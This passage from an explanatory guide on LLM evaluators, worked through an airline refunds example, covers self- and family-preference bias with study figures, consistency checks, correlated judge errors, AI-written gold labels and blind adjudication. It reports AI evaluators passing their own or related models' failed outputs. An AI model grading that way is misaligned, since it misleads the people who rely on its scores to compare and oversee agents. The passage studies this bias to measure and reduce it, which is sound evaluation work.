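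The airline can divide the work without hiring anyone. Engineers write the prompt, the refunds staff label episodes from the policy without seeing that prompt, and the manager responsible for wrongful cancellations sets the tolerance before the test. A very small company can at least ask an outsider to label 30 episodes from the policy alone. If the insurance error affects 6% of episodes, as it does here, a random sample of 30 has an 84% chance of including at least one example.

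### Evaluators and agents from the same model family

An evaluator may also not be independent of the agent it tests. Self-preference is a model's tendency to score its own output higher than it deserves, and family preference is the same tendency towards the output of related models. Both are hard to measure because a good model's output may deserve high scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a model's scores for its own answers with gold judgements of the same answers, and counts only the difference as bias.

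Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separate quality from preference in a different way. They had models from four open-weight families choose between answers in 9,312 trials, and no model judged its own answers. The obvious test asks whether the Qwen evaluator supports Qwen answers more than it supports others. But Qwen's answers were the strongest, so every evaluator tended to support them. Awuni and colleagues instead held the answers fixed and changed the evaluator:

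| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family | Average support from the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

All four families gained between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. The obvious test would have made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, although their gains were equal. The preference remained when the researchers controlled for blind human judgements of quality. Models could predict text from related models more easily, and controlling for this removed 61% of the measured effect, though that doesn't prove that familiarity caused it.

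*Play Favorites* (2025) found family preference in GPT and Claude evaluators but not in Llama or Mistral ones. The Llama result differs from Awuni and colleagues' finding, perhaps because the studies used different models and methods.

Evaluators can still favour their own outputs when strict criteria leave less room for taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contained commas. Among outputs that failed a criterion, some evaluators were over 50% more likely to pass their own than those of unrelated models. On programming tests, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to pass its own failed outputs, although it was also the most accurate evaluator there, at 97%. When items were grouped by difficulty, that ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups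 and to zero in the easiest, so difficulty explained part of it.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers too high by more than four points out of 100. The reference was a majority vote of five other models, so this figure compares GPT-5 with those models, not with physicians. Taking a majority vote of several evaluators reduced self-preference on the comma-style criteria but did not eliminate it.

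The effect on the airline is larger when its agents fail more often. Suppose two agents are equally good, but the evaluator misses 25% of one agent's failures and 37.5% of the other's, which comes from the evaluator's own family. If both truly pass 90% of episodes, their reported pass rates are 88.0% and 89.3%. If both truly pass 60%, the reported rates are 67% and 72%, and that five-point gap could easily decide which agent the airline buys.

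An evaluator from a third model family avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. When a grader shares a developer with a model it ranks, *JHealthBench-L* also reports that model's rank under a second grader. Using a different grader will not always change the ranking. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge 26 models for harmful social behaviour, such as excessive flattery. It placed Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra ahead of every Claude model, and evaluators from OpenAI and Google produced nearly the same ranking. But the models' violation rates ranged from 14% to 67%, and a bias of a few points matters most between models with similar scores.

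### Checks that need no human labels

Some evaluator errors can be found without gold labels because the verdicts contradict each other. SAGE, a test suite by Feng and colleagues, has 650 questions with six answers each, and the evaluator compares every pair of answers in both orders. One measure, instability, is the share of pairs that the evaluator judges differently when the order is swapped. The other is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking.

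If an evaluator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, at least one of the three verdicts is wrong, whatever the true ranking is. Contradictions therefore set a minimum number of errors. Across 13 models, both measures correlated at almost 0.9 with error rates on a labelled benchmark. The most consistent model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was unstable on 7% of pairs when the answers differed widely in quality and on 25% when they were similar.

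The number of contradictions sets no maximum on the errors, because a consistent evaluator can still be wrong.

Feng and colleagues also tested people and concluded that human labels are an unreliable standard, because the people's judgements were unstable on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. But the comparison is unfair to the people. Each model was compared with itself, while different people judged the two orders of each pair, so the human figures include ordinary disagreement between individuals. A fairer comparison would have the same person judge both orders some weeks apart.

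The method's main attraction is its low cost. A full run of 19,500 judgements costs less than $7, and Feng and colleagues estimate that the same work by human experts would cost about $82,000. The airline's evaluator does not compare answers, but a similar test is easy to devise. It would use a cancellation that only a recent booking could justify, and change only the time since booking. If the evaluator fails the agent at 30 hours and passes it at 40, one of those verdicts must be wrong, wherever the policy sets its limit.

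Corrada-Emmanuel uses disagreement between evaluators to raise alarms. Suppose two evaluators score the same 200 unlabelled episodes, and the airline requires each to pass at least 90% of the good episodes and fail at least 70% of the bad ones. Evaluator A fails 10 episodes, so it can meet the standard only if at most 14 episodes are bad. Evaluator B passes 150, so it can meet the standard only if at most 166 are good, which means at least 34 are bad. Both conditions can't hold, so at least one evaluator is below standard.

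This alarm never goes off falsely, provided every episode has a right verdict. However, it doesn't identify the faulty evaluator, and this version uses only totals. If A and B each marked 38 episodes as failed, it wouldn't go off even if they had no episodes in common. A version that compares verdicts item by item would catch this, because two evaluators that each find 70% of the failures must have at least 40% of them in common.

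No alarm of this kind can detect a mistake that all the evaluators share, and such mistakes are common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer for each of 1,000 items. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such item. On 29 of the 51, the models all gave the same wrong answer, so there was no disagreement to detect.

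Kohli expresses this as a number of effective votes. For *k* evaluators whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

With nine evaluators and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more evaluators of the same kind cannot raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, so an airline that sent only disputed episodes to people would miss many errors in the undisputed ones.

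### Gold labels written by AI

A team can also have a stronger model write the gold labels and use them to check a cheaper evaluator. This shows where the two differ, which is useful if the stronger model is reliable. Errors they share will make the cheaper one look more accurate than it is.

Suppose the stronger model labels 36 of the airline's 40 true failures as failures and the other four as passes. The evaluator catches 30 of the 40, and its ten misses include those four. Measured against the AI labels, its fail recall is 30 out of 36, or 83%, although its true recall is 75%. If the evaluator had instead caught those four and 26 others, its measured recall would be 26 out of 36, or 72%, and its four correct verdicts would count as false alarms.

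AI labels are more trustworthy on some tasks than on others. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5.1 and one person independently label 183 items. The two agreed on 93% of items that asked whether evidence supported an answer (kappa 0.81), but on 58% of items that asked for an ordinary preference between two responses (kappa 0.29). Most of the 183 were items that at least one evaluator had apparently got wrong, so agreement would probably be higher on a random sample.

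That pattern suggests the airline could let a strong model label simple comparisons between a booking and the policy, but not the quality of an apology. People should still label a random sample of the same episodes, including ones where the two models agree. The team can then estimate how often the AI labels are wrong.

### When the evaluator is better than its labellers

On some tasks the evaluator may be more accurate than the people who check it. Several participants in Shankar and colleagues' study did not trust their own grades on criteria such as word count. A person reading a 300-step trace may miss a changed field that a model catches. If the gold labels count as correct by definition, the evaluator's score drops each time it is right and the label is wrong.

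As an evaluator improves, errors in the gold labels cause a larger share of its disagreements with them. Suppose 3% of the gold labels are wrong and the evaluator independently errs on 9% of episodes. Label errors cause about a quarter of the disagreements. If the evaluator's error rate drops to 1%, they cause about three quarters. A team that kept rewriting the prompt to remove disagreements would then mostly be teaching the evaluator to copy the labellers' mistakes.

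Blind adjudication can show whether the evaluator or the label is wrong. In Li and colleagues' study, one team member reviewed every item from a set of 990 items where GPT-6 Astra or JEV, a fast commercial evaluator, disagreed with the benchmark's label. The reviewer saw neither the label nor the evaluators' verdicts, and 20 items on which the label and all the evaluators agreed served as controls. Where the reviewer and Claude differed, an author decided.

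On HaluEval, which tests whether evidence supports an answer, both evaluators appeared to fail on the same 26 of 240 items, but the evidence did not support the benchmark's label on 24 of those. Correcting the labels raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 86.7% to 98.3% and JEV's from 87.5% to 95.8%. The wrong labels had lowered both scores and reversed the evaluators' ranking.

The result was different on JudgeBench, which tests harder reasoning. Reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 57 of the 69 items where the evaluators differed and with JEV on one, so the labels had been right about which evaluator was better. Where both evaluators disagreed with the label, the reviewers upheld the label four times, sided with the evaluators once, and could not decide ten times. A strong evaluator's disagreement with a label is therefore a reason to recheck the label, but not to change it.

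The study's protocol called for a second human reviewer, but Claude filled that role, which Li and colleagues record as a deviation. With only 20 controls, they also had little chance of finding errors that the labels and both evaluators shared.

An adjudicator needs some advantage over the original labellers, or the review only adds another opinion of the same quality. For the airline, this advantage could be more time, the insurance contract, or a list of the events each side relied on, with nothing to show which side was the model. If the adjudicator still cannot decide, the airline can look for later evidence, such as whether the insurer accepted the customer's claim.
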